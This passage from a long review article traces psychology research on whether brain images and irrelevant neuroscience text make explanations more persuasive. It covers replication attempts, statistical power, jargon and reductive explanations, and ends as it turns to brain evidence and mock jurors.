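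The first five experiments used the article without the expert's criticism. By then Michael's team had noticed that the image's effect in the original data was larger when the article included criticism, so they used that version in the other five. Positive differences in the table mean that participants agreed more when the article included the image.

| Participants | People | Expert criticism | Difference in points | 95% interval |
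|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 197 | No | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| New Zealand undergraduates | 75 | No | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.48 |
| New Zealand high school students | 45 | No | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.39 |
| Mechanical Turk | 368 | No | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| New Zealand psychology students | 529 | No | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Mechanical Turk | 113 | Yes | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| General public | 68 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
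| Mechanical Turk | 191 | Yes | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |
| Mechanical Turk | 194 | Yes | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| Mechanical Turk | 191 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.17 |

Six of the differences were positive and four were negative. Only the difference in the general-public experiment, which had 34 people per group, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). The biggest differences came from small experiments, whose results vary most by chance. In the experiment with 529 students, the image raised agreement by 0.04 points, and the top of the interval, 0.14, was about half the original difference of 0.26.

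Michael's team then pooled their ten results with McCabe and Castel's two, one from each version of the article. The average shift was 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. That is equivalent to about seven readers in 100 moving up one step on the scale, compared with 26 in 100 in the original experiment.

This average includes the result that the replications were meant to check. The ten new experiments alone average about 0.04 points, and their interval extends below zero. The pooled estimate also excludes online participants who failed an attention check, between 24% and 31% in each experiment. Including them lowers the estimate from 0.07 to 0.04.

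Michael and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid larger effects for some readers or in some settings. The true effects varied between experiments with an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 points, and zero variation was also plausible. These figures give a prediction interval of about −0.1 to just over 0.2 points for a new experiment with the same article, so McCabe and Castel's result would be unusual even allowing for this variation. Neither age nor education changed the image's effect. The image looked more persuasive on paper than online, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

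In the original data, criticism oddly seemed to strengthen the picture's influence. The new experiments didn't clearly repeat that pattern either. The average shift was about 0.07 points in the new experiments with criticism and 0.02 in those without, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What 108 people can detect

A small true effect would explain why one experiment found a significant result and most others did not. Individual ratings in Michael's experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, so the pooled shift of 0.07 is a *d* of about 0.11. Suppose that the true value is slightly higher, at 0.13. McCabe and Castel's experiment with the BBC article had 108 students, or 54 with the image and 54 without. For groups of that size, the standard error of *d*, which measures how far estimates typically stray from the true value by chance, is about

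√(1/54 + 1/54) = 0.19.

To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be nearly two standard errors from zero, which here means a *d* of at least 0.38. The true value of 0.13 is 1.3 standard errors below that threshold. Estimates land that far above the true value about 10% of the time, so that is the chance that an experiment of this size would detect the effect. With the pooled value of 0.11, the chance is 9%. An 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.13 would require about 1,860 people, nearly as many as Michael's team tested in all ten experiments.

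The same arithmetic shows how a small study can exaggerate an effect. If the true *d* is 0.13, an estimate from 108 people must be at least 0.38, about three times too large, to be significant in the expected direction. McCabe and Castel reported 0.40, just above that minimum. Their result is consistent with a very small effect overestimated by chance, but equally consistent with a true effect of about 0.4 in 2007.

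### The text effect in new samples

Michael and colleagues considered whether readers had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. If so, irrelevant neuroscience text should also have lost its influence. To test this, they repeated part of Weisberg's study five times on Mechanical Turk, with 797 people in total. Each person rated circular explanations either with or without the neuroscience text.

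The added text raised satisfaction ratings in all five experiments, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and four of the five increases were significant. Pooling these results with Weisberg's original result gives an increase of 0.40 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.57). Individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, so the pooled increase is a *d* of about 0.4, nearly four times the pooled effect of the brain image.

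The new experiments alone average about 0.34 points, less than half of the 0.89 that Weisberg's novices showed. So the original text experiment also seems to have exaggerated its effect, as one would expect from a study of 81 people. But the text replications still found a smaller effect, whereas the image replications found almost none.

The two sets of replications don't allow a direct comparison of words and pictures, because they kept the original studies' different questions. A brain image might make a circular explanation more satisfying, and neuroscience text might have little effect on agreement with a conclusion, but neither set of experiments tested those combinations.

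### When readers can compare

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko's *Fooled By the Brain* (2013) reports four experiments that repeated parts of the 2008 research, some closely and some with new materials, and found no effect of brain images. Schweitzer took up the question after research on mock jurors, in which he had expected such images to be persuasive but could not find the effect. ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'* quotes him as saying that failing to find the effect did not mean the 2008 studies were flawed.

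The team ran a fifth experiment under conditions that should have favoured the image. They used weak arguments, kept neuroscience terms out of the text, and chose a realistic three-dimensional brain of the kind that had done best in Keehner's study. Participants read two invented research summaries, one with the brain image and one without, so they could compare the two.

This time the image had an effect. According to the KNKX commentary, readers thought better of the second summary if it was the only one of the two with the brain image. The image seems to have needed a contrast, because someone reading a single weak article has little to judge it against. After reading a weak article without a brain scan, they can notice that the next one has a scan and give it credit for that.

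One positive result after four null ones is reason for caution, because five experiments would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if brain images had no effect. But the finding fits the earlier results. In McCabe and Castel's experiments on reasoning, every student saw more than one kind of picture, whereas Hook and Farah's participants each saw one kind throughout and Michael's each read only one article. Comparing pictures could therefore explain some of the original effect on ratings of reasoning, but not the result with the BBC article, which each student read in only one version.

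A comparison effect could also matter outside the laboratory, because many people read several science stories in a row, and only some of those stories include brain scans. Schweitzer thought it could matter in court, where jurors weigh competing experts.

However, readers who can compare explanations with and without a brain image do not always favour those with the image. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) gave 91 students 18 explanations adapted from Weisberg's. Each student saw a third of them with no added neuroscience, a third with an irrelevant sentence about the brain at the end, and a third with both the sentence and a matching brain image from a journal article.

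The sentence raised ratings of the argument by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. Adding the image raised them by another 0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.27. The image therefore added little or nothing once the text had mentioned the brain, even though the students could compare the versions. Schweitzer's fifth experiment may have found an image effect because its summaries lacked neuroscience terms, which left the picture as the only sign of brain research.

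### Understanding and attention

All the experiments so far asked readers to judge a piece of research, but in 2013 Ikeda and colleagues asked readers to judge their own understanding. Participants read a text about brain-imaging findings, rated how well they had understood it, and then took a comprehension test. In the first experiment, people who saw brain images with the text rated their understanding higher than people who read the text alone, but they did no better on the test. In the second, ratings were also higher with brain images than with bar graphs.

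This effect differs from persuasion, and it may be more troubling for anyone who teaches with pictures, because readers who believe they have understood a text have less reason to reread it or ask questions. The result also conflicts with part of what Michael's team had speculated, which was that most people can't connect a picture of the frontal lobes to anything they know, so it would neither help them understand a text any more than an ink blot would nor make the text feel easier to understand. Ikeda's test scores are consistent with the first prediction, but the ratings of felt understanding contradict the second.

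Brain images might also persuade by attracting attention. Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, tracked the eye movements of 73 students who read about a court case. The page included either a scan of the defendant's brain or a bar graph of brain activity. Students looked at the bar graph more often than at the scan (0.96 versus 0.72 fixations per 10,000 pixels). Most of the difference came from the captions, which drew nearly twice as many fixations under the graph as under the scan. This may be because a bar graph makes little sense without its labels, while a dark patch on a brain scan can seem to need no explanation.

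The experiment does not support the idea that brain images capture attention, but it used a black-and-white scan of brain structure. People might have looked longer at a colourful fMRI map.

### Context and the slant of the article

By 2016 some researchers had moved from asking whether brain images persuade to asking when they do. Jay Van Bavel and Dominic Packer had proposed this change in the Scientific American article, drawing on older theories of persuasion. They thought an image's influence probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether readers are motivated and able to think the message through.

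Popescu, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *A Reexamination of the Neurorealism Effect*, tested one kind of context, an article's stance for or against using fMRI to detect states of mind. They gave 112 undergraduates in Maine either a favourable article about practical uses in medicine, forensics and personnel management, or a critical one about ethical problems and technical limits. Half of each group saw an fMRI image. The students then rated their agreement with the article's discussion of fMRI, including five possible uses such as detecting lies, romantic feelings or the motivation to buy something.

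Agreement averaged 3.70 for the favourable article and 3.38 for the critical one, a significant difference. It was slightly lower with the image (3.48) than without it (3.62), but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.20). The image had no clear effect with either article.

Popescu's team had predicted that the image would make no difference and reported that their data confirmed this, but a sample of 112 is too small to confirm it. The 95% interval for the image's effect runs from a *d* of about −0.6 to 0.1, which makes a large boost unlikely but doesn't rule out an effect of the size Michael's team estimated. It makes sense that slant had an effect, because the favourable and critical articles gave readers different facts and arguments, which, unlike a decorative picture, should affect what readers think.

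### Why the original result did not return

Chance is the simplest explanation for McCabe and Castel's result with the BBC article. The experiment was small, its *p*-value was 0.03, and ten attempts with the same article produced an average effect close to zero. Chance is a less convincing explanation for their experiment with fictitious articles, which were rated higher with a brain image than with a bar graph (*p* = 0.004). Farah and Hook's objection about unequal information and Schweitzer's finding about comparison could each explain a real difference in those ratings.

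Schweitzer's team instead preferred the explanation that the effect was real in 2008 and faded as people grew used to brain scans. BPS Research Digest raised the same possibility in a 2013 headline, *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* Press coverage of neuroscience had become more critical in those years, and the philosopher Stephan Schleim suggested in a comment on Neurocritic's post that this could have weakened an already small effect.

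Irrelevant neuroscience text still influenced people in Michael's experiments, which is the main evidence against the idea that the brain-image effect faded as people got used to the pictures. Hook and Farah also took this as a sign that the public had not become much savvier. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people could tire of the pictures while still trusting the words. But when McCabe and Castel published their result, they suggested that students' exposure to brain images in the press was already limiting the effect. If so, fading could explain the replications only if a few more years of exposure had removed most of the remaining effect. Only experiments spread over many years can test the idea properly, and the first pooled analysis of such experiments came in 2023.

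Michael and colleagues also suggested that brain images may add little to articles whose text already mentions the brain. Fernandez-Duque's results support this, since the sentence produced almost all of the effect and the picture almost none. The suggestion could explain why brain images have little effect in general, but not why the replications failed, because McCabe and Castel's students read the same BBC article, including its neuroscience. Schweitzer's fifth experiment is some evidence against even the general explanation, because the summaries lacked neuroscience terms and the image still seemed to have an effect only when participants could make a comparison.

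A later study, described by Medical Xpress (2018), did find an effect. Soo-hyun Im and colleagues gave people popular articles on educational topics. Readers rated the articles as more scientifically credible when they included both a written description of neuroscience findings and a colourful brain image. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for readers' familiarity with education, attitude to psychology and knowledge of neuroscience. The neuroscience may have stood out more in these articles because, unlike the BBC article, they were not about the brain.

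In the KNKX commentary, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that brain images provoke two opposing intuitions. People find a picture of activity in a particular part of the brain more real than a description of a belief or an emotion, but they also resist the idea that mental life is only brain activity. The two reactions might partly cancel out and produce small, inconsistent effects. Hook and Farah's questionnaire doesn't support this, since dualists and physicalists responded to the images similarly. But it measured only the beliefs people were willing to state, and Lombrozo's idea is about intuitions that the same person may hold at once.

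Ratings of credibility may miss other effects of brain images. In an email that Neurocritic published, Deena Weisberg accepted that images might not make findings more credible, but thought they might make people want to read an article or fund the research. Hook and Farah's larger experiments found no such effect on ratings of interest or of support for spending taxpayers' money on the research. But these were still ratings, from people paid to read whatever appeared on the screen. Another commenter on the same post, J. Zevin, proposed measuring behaviour instead, by comparing how many people clicked on each of two advertisements for a brain-training product. One would claim that the training improves IQ scores, and the other that it increases activity in brain regions associated with higher scores.

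## 2009 to 2019: what makes irrelevant neuroscience text satisfying

Irrelevant neuroscience text raised satisfaction with circular explanations in the original 2008 experiment and in all five replications by Michael's team. Those experiments could not show why, because the added text changed several things at once. It made the explanations longer and more technical, appealed to a prestigious science, and described mental life in terms of something more basic. Over the following decade, psychologists tried to separate the effects of these changes, and a few later experiments reused the same explanations.

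### Length and sentence structure

Neuroskeptic objected in January 2009 that people tend to prefer longer explanations, and that the explanations with neuroscience were longer. They were also more complex, because they gave both a psychological account and a neural one. Neuroskeptic proposed a third version, "double psychology", with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience. If readers liked that version just as much, the effect would not be due to the neuroscience.

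Fernandez-Duque and colleagues noticed that in the plain circular version of the curse-of-knowledge item, the word "because" came directly before the restatement, which made the circularity easy to see. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduced the frontal lobe circuits, and the restatement followed in a separate sentence. Any inserted phrase might have hidden the circularity in the same way.

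In their experiments, the team left the explanation unchanged and added the neuroscience as a separate sentence at the end. That sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points in the experiment with brain images, so the effect does not require a disguised restatement. A second experiment, with 90 students, compared three endings: no addition, a neuroscience sentence, and a social science sentence of similar length. For a finding about mental rotation (imagining an object turning), the neuroscience sentence described activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social science sentence said that a society's level of industrialisation influences how people perceive complex objects. Compared with no addition, the neuroscience sentences raised ratings by 0.48 points. The social science sentences raised them by 0.18 points, which was not a significant increase (*p* = 0.11) and was significantly less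 than the increase from neuroscience.

The weakness of this control is that readers may find a remark about industrialisation irrelevant and rate the explanation lower for it. Weisberg and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015. They took four of the original 18 findings and wrote each explanation in a short and a long form, with and without neuroscience. The long form without neuroscience added only more psychology, much as Neuroskeptic had suggested. They assigned each of 381 students and Mechanical Turk workers to one of the four combinations, and each person rated four explanations from −3 to +3.

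| Comparison | Lower average | Higher average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without and with neuroscience | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Short and long | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Circular and good | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Neuroscience raised ratings even when the explanations were equally long, so length cannot account for the whole effect. But longer explanations also got higher ratings, by just as much, and the two effects were independent. The 2008 experiment compared short explanations without neuroscience to long ones with it, so if the two effects add up, length may have produced about half of the difference in its ratings.

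The remaining effect of neuroscience was small, about a third of the benefit of a real explanation and an eighth of the standard deviation of single ratings. It also varied between the four findings. It was absent for one about seeing and imagining objects, where the good and circular explanations differed by only a few words and readers could hardly tell them apart. It was weak for the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice a second target that appears soon after the first. The neuroscience in that item was in a separate sentence, which Weisberg's team thought helped readers see that it was irrelevant. That can't be a general rule, because Fernandez-Duque's neuroscience was always in a separate sentence and still had a large effect.

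### Technical terms

Technical vocabulary added nothing to a plain mention of the brain. Weisberg's team tested this with 170 people, using the same four findings. Half read explanations that mentioned the brain in ordinary words, such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and the others read versions with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The two kinds of explanation received practically the same average rating, 0.29.

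Short explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03. This comparison is less secure because the researchers reused the ratings of 90 people from the length experiment. Those people did not have to justify each rating, and the researchers did not remove inattentive people from the group, although they did so in the vocabulary experiment.

Later experiments found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying after all. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, on topics from several sciences. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points. For example, one circular explanation of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was that crushing candy can result in visible light, and the jargon version added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Jargon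 did not significantly change satisfaction with complete explanations, which set out each step between cause and effect, and it made them harder to understand.

The two teams used different comparisons, which may explain their different results. Weisberg's team compared explanations containing technical terms with explanations that referred plainly to the brain, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo compared them with explanations that had neither. A plain reference to the brain may already have the same effect as technical terms.

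According to Cruz and Lombrozo, readers notice that a circular explanation has a gap and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Several of their results support this. Readers judged circular explanations to have fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and that judgement statistically accounted for much of the increase in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also increased satisfaction, so readers could not have been relying on knowledge of the terms. When participants tried to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled version fell by 0.42 points. The same exercise lowers people's ratings of how well they understand a zipper or a can opener.

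However, if readers use neuroscience only to fill gaps, it should not improve explanations that already give a reason. It didn't in 2008, but Fernandez-Duque's team found that it raised ratings of good and circular explanations by similar amounts in every experiment. The statistical model that best fitted Weisberg's 2015 data on length also gave neuroscience the same effect on both. Perhaps readers thought the good explanations had gaps too, since each was only a few sentences long. But Cruz and Lombrozo found no benefit from jargon in explanations of intermediate completeness, which counts against this suggestion.

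### Choosing between two explanations

Raising a bad explanation's rating does not necessarily make people prefer it to a good one. In another experiment in the 2015 paper, 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation of the same finding side by side and chose the more satisfying one or called them equal. They picked the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did.

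People could therefore still tell good explanations from bad ones when both included neuroscience, but it misled them when only the worse explanation included it. Some of the fall in correct choices may reflect indecision, because the analysis counted "both are equal" as a failure to choose the good explanation. The published percentages don't separate people who switched to the circular explanation from people who could no longer decide.

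Most of the effect came from undergraduates. Among Mechanical Turk workers, adding neuroscience to the circular explanation made no significant difference compared with pairs without any. Participants also gave reasons for their choices. Of the reasons that mentioned the brain, 84% cited it as a strength, and undergraduates gave such reasons about twice as often as the online workers. One participant wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". An undergraduate objected that "saying because of frontal lobe areas is not a sufficient explanation".

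Weisberg's team suspected that psychology classes had taught the students to value neuroscience. Students and online workers differ in many other ways, including age (the students averaged about 20 and the workers 41), so the experiment can't show that classes were responsible. In the experiments where people rated one explanation at a time, neuroscience affected the two groups about equally.

### The prestige of science

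Neuroscience may impress readers simply because it is a respected science. If so, other respected sciences should impress them too. Fernandez-Duque's team asked students to rate nine disciplines for rigour, social prestige and the gap in knowledge between experts and laypeople. Neuroscience came first, followed by biology, chemistry and genetics, with psychology below them and social sciences such as sociology at the bottom.

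The team then ran two experiments in which every explanation ended with an irrelevant sentence from neuroscience, a "hard" science or a social science. The hard sciences included genetics, biochemistry, physics, mathematics and computer science. For a finding about confirmation bias, the neuroscience sentence said the task activates the amygdala. The hard-science sentence said the activity of a gene for a stress-hormone receptor affects responses to emotional messages, and the social-science sentence said the number of people in the room affects the size of the bias. The table shows the differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale.

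| Students | Neuroscience minus hard science | Neuroscience minus social science | Hard science minus social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, on paper | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 108, online at another university | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.07 |

In both experiments, students rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience higher than those with irrelevant hard science. Hard science outscored social science only in the first experiment, although the students admired the hard sciences far more. Prestige alone evidently does little to make an explanation of behaviour more satisfying. Fernandez-Duque's team concluded that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, and so as the natural place to look for the causes of behaviour.

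The comparison is not entirely fair to the hard sciences, because some of their sentences had little to do with the finding. For an experiment on babies' arithmetic, the hard-science sentence was about a formula for how long the eyes take to reach a target, while the neuroscience sentence named a brain area active in the babies during the task. These two experiments also had no version without an added sentence, so they can't show whether hard science improved the explanations.

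Another version of the prestige explanation is that people doubt psychology's scientific standing, so anything more scientific makes it look better. Soo-hyun Im's study of articles on education is some evidence against this, because the effect it found remained when the researchers controlled for readers' attitudes to psychology.

In one case, material from a hard science did impress readers. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk who reported having a master's degree or a doctorate. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. Eriksson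 had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

Participants rated the quality of the research 4.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 when its abstract contained the equation (95% interval about 1.8 to 7.6). The result depended on the participants' field.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
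|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Participants judged different things in Eriksson's experiment and Fernandez-Duque's, which may be why the results seem to conflict on whether an irrelevant piece of hard science helps. An equation can make research look more rigorous without explaining anything, and readers who couldn't follow it might reasonably have assumed that the researchers had done additional work. A sentence about a gene doesn't suggest that the psychologists did any extra work, and it doesn't help explain the behaviour.

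### Whether expertise protects readers

Eriksson tested the difference between fields directly and found it significant (*p* = 0.006), whereas the 2008 paper analysed its three groups separately. Eriksson suspected that mathematical training was responsible, but noted that people who take science degrees may differ from others in other ways. The estimate for graduates in mathematics, science and technology is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 3, so the equation may have lowered their ratings of the abstract or raised them slightly.

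The equation affected people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as it affected those who had read between 10 and 100.

General reasoning ability seems to offer little protection either. Fernandez-Duque's team gave students logic puzzles and a short test of whether they check the first answer that comes to mind. In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least some of these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their satisfaction with explanations about as much as it did for other students. Only one of the many correlations the team checked suggested any protection, and it was weak.

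These results leave open whether the experts in 2008 resisted the neuroscience because they knew the subject or because of their broader scientific training. Testing experts on explanations from outside their own field could help separate these two possibilities. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) did this with scientists and philosophers in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*

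### Whether the added text is really irrelevant

If the brain produces behaviour, readers may reasonably consider a sentence about the brain more relevant than one about a gene or an equation. Critics could therefore object that the added text improves an explanation, much as McCabe and Castel's brain image gave slightly better evidence than the bar graph.

Fernandez-Duque's team tested one form of this objection. They showed 39 students the added sentences on their own and asked how well each would suit an academic publication or a textbook. On a seven-point scale, the hard-science sentences averaged 5.03, the neuroscience sentences 4.57 and the social science sentences 4.36. Neuroscience did not score higher than hard science, so its advantage in the main experiments seems to have come from its connection with behaviour. Only about 13 students rated each kind of sentence, however, so the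 test could have missed a moderate difference. The team also accepted that relevance can be a legitimate part of an argument's quality.

Meyer and Keil (2024) go further in defending readers, arguing in *Circular but Suggestive* that a circular explanation in more basic terms can be useful even though it doesn't explain anything. Frank Keil was also one of the researchers who ran the 2008 text experiments. One of the new examples is that vocal cords change pitch by changing how fast the air vibrates. This only restates what changing pitch means, but the reader learns from it that the mechanism has to alter the frequency of a vibration. Someone looking for the real explanation would then know to ask what can speed up or slow down the vibrations.

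Meyer and Keil asked 260 people to rate how much insight they got from one-sentence explanations of vocal cords, refrigerators, liquid crystal displays and the pupil of the eye, on a 100-point scale from "not much" to "a lot". Circular explanations scored about 12 points higher when they used more basic terms than when they used everyday terms. Real explanations, such as that muscles stretch or shorten the vocal cords, scored about 20 points higher than the circular ones in everyday terms.

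In a second experiment, 89 people also rated how far each of these more basic circular sentences narrowed down the possible mechanisms and how much it would help them search for more information. Both ratings correlated with ratings of insight (0.50 and 0.42, respectively). People who said they already knew the content of a sentence found it about as insightful as people who did not, which suggests that the benefit did not come from learning a new fact. However, the same correlations could arise if people gave sentences they liked high scores on all three questions. The ratings also do not show that the sentences helped anyone find an explanation.

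The argument also applies less well to the original neuroscience text. Describing pitch as frequency gives precise information about what the vocal cords have to do. Saying that frontal lobe circuits are involved in self-knowledge only gives a location, and most readers could not use that to work out why people overestimate what others know. The experts in 2008 rated good explanations lower with such text than without it, which would be surprising if the text gave a useful hint.

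Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) had participants read a mock news article about psychological research with a flaw in it. When the article included irrelevant neuroscience, participants felt that they understood the phenomenon better, but they were no better at spotting the flaw. Weisberg and colleagues note that the effect also held when the comparison article had no neuroscience but was the same length. Participants could in principle still have learned something from the neuroscience that a search for the flaw would not reveal.

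In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of relevance by showing people no explanations. They gave 82 students and online workers descriptions of scientific phenomena and asked which of six methods, such as analysing chemical composition, neural activity or human behaviour, would help explain them. People mostly chose methods from the same field as the phenomenon or from the next more basic one. They were somewhat more likely to choose neuroscience for a psychological phenomenon than to choose the next more basic science for phenomena in other fields.

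Participants saw no added text, so their answers could not have reflected information in it that the experimenters had missed. But the experiment measured where readers expect to find explanations, not whether irrelevant neuroscience satisfies them. A person can sensibly think that brain activity could help to explain behaviour without being satisfied by an empty statement about the frontal lobes. Still, this expectation may be why irrelevant neuroscience looks like an explanation.

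### A preference for more basic sciences

The choices in that experiment fit the idea that people prefer reductive explanations, which account for something in terms of its smaller parts or more fundamental processes. On this view, neuroscience makes explanations of behaviour more satisfying only because it is the next level down from psychology, and chemistry should do the same for explanations in biology.

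In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this across six sciences, ordered from social science at the top down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They took four phenomena from each science and wrote a good and a bad explanation of each. Every explanation had two versions, one that used only the terms of that science and one that added irrelevant information from the science below. For physics, the added information referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The two versions differed in length by no more than four words, and experts in each field confirmed that the added information explained nothing further.

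One item was about male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females but bob faster when another male is near. The good explanation was that males see each other as rivals and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was only that males bob their heads more when they notice other males, as is common in the mating season. The reductive version of each added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised levels of testosterone and other hormones.

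Hopkins's team randomly assigned 259 people to explanations that were all reductive or all non-reductive, and each person rated 12. On a scale from −3 to +3, the reductive explanations averaged 1.26 and the non-reductive ones 1.04. This difference of 0.22 points is nearly the same as the effect of neuroscience in the 2015 experiment on length, and much smaller than the difference between good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53).

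The overall average overstates the evidence that the effect extends beyond psychology. When the researchers analysed each science separately, the effect was significant only for psychology, though neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics showed effects in the same direction that were not quite significant. For social science the effect was reversed, with reductive explanations averaging 0.90 and the others 1.13. The effect for psychology did not differ significantly from the effect for neuroscience, the next science down, so the results also don't show that pairing psychology with neuroscience is special.

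The social science result counts against both reduction and prestige as explanations of the effect. Psychology is more basic than social science, and participants in this study rated it more rigorous, difficult and prestigious, yet adding psychology did not make explanations of social phenomena more satisfying. The neuroscience result slightly favours reduction. Participants tended to prefer reductive explanations of neuroscience findings even though these drew on biology, which they rated below neuroscience.

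Later attempts to reproduce the general effect failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records one from Boyce and colleagues' (2023) report on student replication projects. The page is named after the journal version of the 2016 study. Reductive information had no significant effect (*p* = 0.38), but neither did the quality of the explanations (*p* = 0.06), which makes a much larger difference. Since the replication couldn't clearly detect a difference of more than a point between good and bad explanations, it had little chance of detecting one of 0.22 from reductive information.

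Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) pose the more serious challenge in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to those of the 2016 study. They could not reproduce the effect, and suggested that it may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference abstract from the same team, reported that it made no difference whether a topic was politically controversial or whether readers were liberal or conservative.

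A general preference for more basic sciences is a doubtful explanation of the original effect. The 2016 study found only a weak preference outside psychology, and three later experiments found none. Neuroscience text has more consistently made explanations of behaviour more satisfying, which suggests that the brain may matter for some reason other than neuroscience being more basic than psychology.

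### Agreement with what readers already believe

The experiments so far mostly used findings that few readers had strong opinions about. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Nicholas Scurich and Adam Shniderman used findings about the death penalty and abortion. They expected people to praise neuroscience that supported their views and criticize neuroscience that did not.

In the first of two experiments, 150 people read a newspaper article about an invented brain-scanning study of violent offenders, some of whom had watched a video of an execution. For half the readers, the scans showed a difference in the prefrontal cortex, and a researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. For the other half, the scans showed no difference, and the researcher concluded that it does not. Readers then answered ten questions about the study and neuroscience, including how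 scientific the study was and how persuasive they found the neuroscience. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave higher ratings when the study's conclusion favored their side.

The same pattern was stronger in the second experiment, which had 149 new participants. Its article said either that scans had shown that second-trimester fetuses feel pain or that scans had failed to show this. Readers who opposed abortion judged the study more favorably when it reported pain, and those who supported abortion judged it more favorably when it did not.

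*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* is good evidence that neuroscience does not override people's convictions. It can't show whether neuroscience makes an argument more convincing, because every article contained neuroscience. An irrelevant brain scan might raise both supporters' and opponents' ratings, even if the two groups still disagreed. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the presence of neuroscience and whether the conclusion agrees with the reader's views.

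### Comparisons nobody made

Length explains part of the original effect, and prestige and technical vocabulary explain little of the rest. The most promising explanations all depend on readers connecting the brain with behaviour. Readers may think the brain causes mental life, use it to fill a gap in an explanation, or take it as a reasonable hint about where to look. These possibilities overlap, since a reader who thinks the brain causes behaviour is likely to accept it as the missing cause in a circular explanation.

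None of these experiments tested the explanations for the effect against each other. That is difficult in psychology because the brain is the next level down from the mind, neuroscience is the science that students admire most, and brain activity is a plausible cause of almost any behaviour. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggested using a disease caused by a mutation in a single gene, such as Huntington's disease. If readers still preferred irrelevant information about the brain to irrelevant information about genes, the brain's appeal would not depend on it being the most obvious cause.

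Another test could vary the wording of the added text. Weisberg and colleagues noticed that neuroscience seemed to have more effect when the text presented it as a cause, as in the claim that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations, but they were comparing only four items, which differed in many other ways. Researchers could present the same brain activity to some readers as the cause of a behaviour and to others as something that accompanies it. If readers are looking for a missing cause, the first version should satisfy them more.

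The explanation with the least support is Bloom's, that evidence of brain activity startles people who think of the mind as nonphysical. Fernandez-Duque's team asked students about dualism in three experiments and found no link between their answers and how much irrelevant neuroscience improved their ratings of explanations. Hook and Farah had already found the same for brain images. Both teams used questionnaires, which could have missed beliefs that people hold only intuitively.

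## 2008 to 2022: brain evidence and mock jurors

The main practical worry about brain images was their use in court, where a juror's opinion of a scan could help send a defendant to prison, a psychiatric hospital or death row. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) describes two early American cases. After John Hinckley tried to assassinate President Reagan in 1981, his lawyers introduced a CT scan of his brain to support a claim of schizophrenia, and he was found not guilty by reason of insanity. A decade later, lawyers for a man named Weinstein, who admitted strangling his wife, used PET scans to argue that a cyst had disrupted his brain function. He later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of manslaughter.

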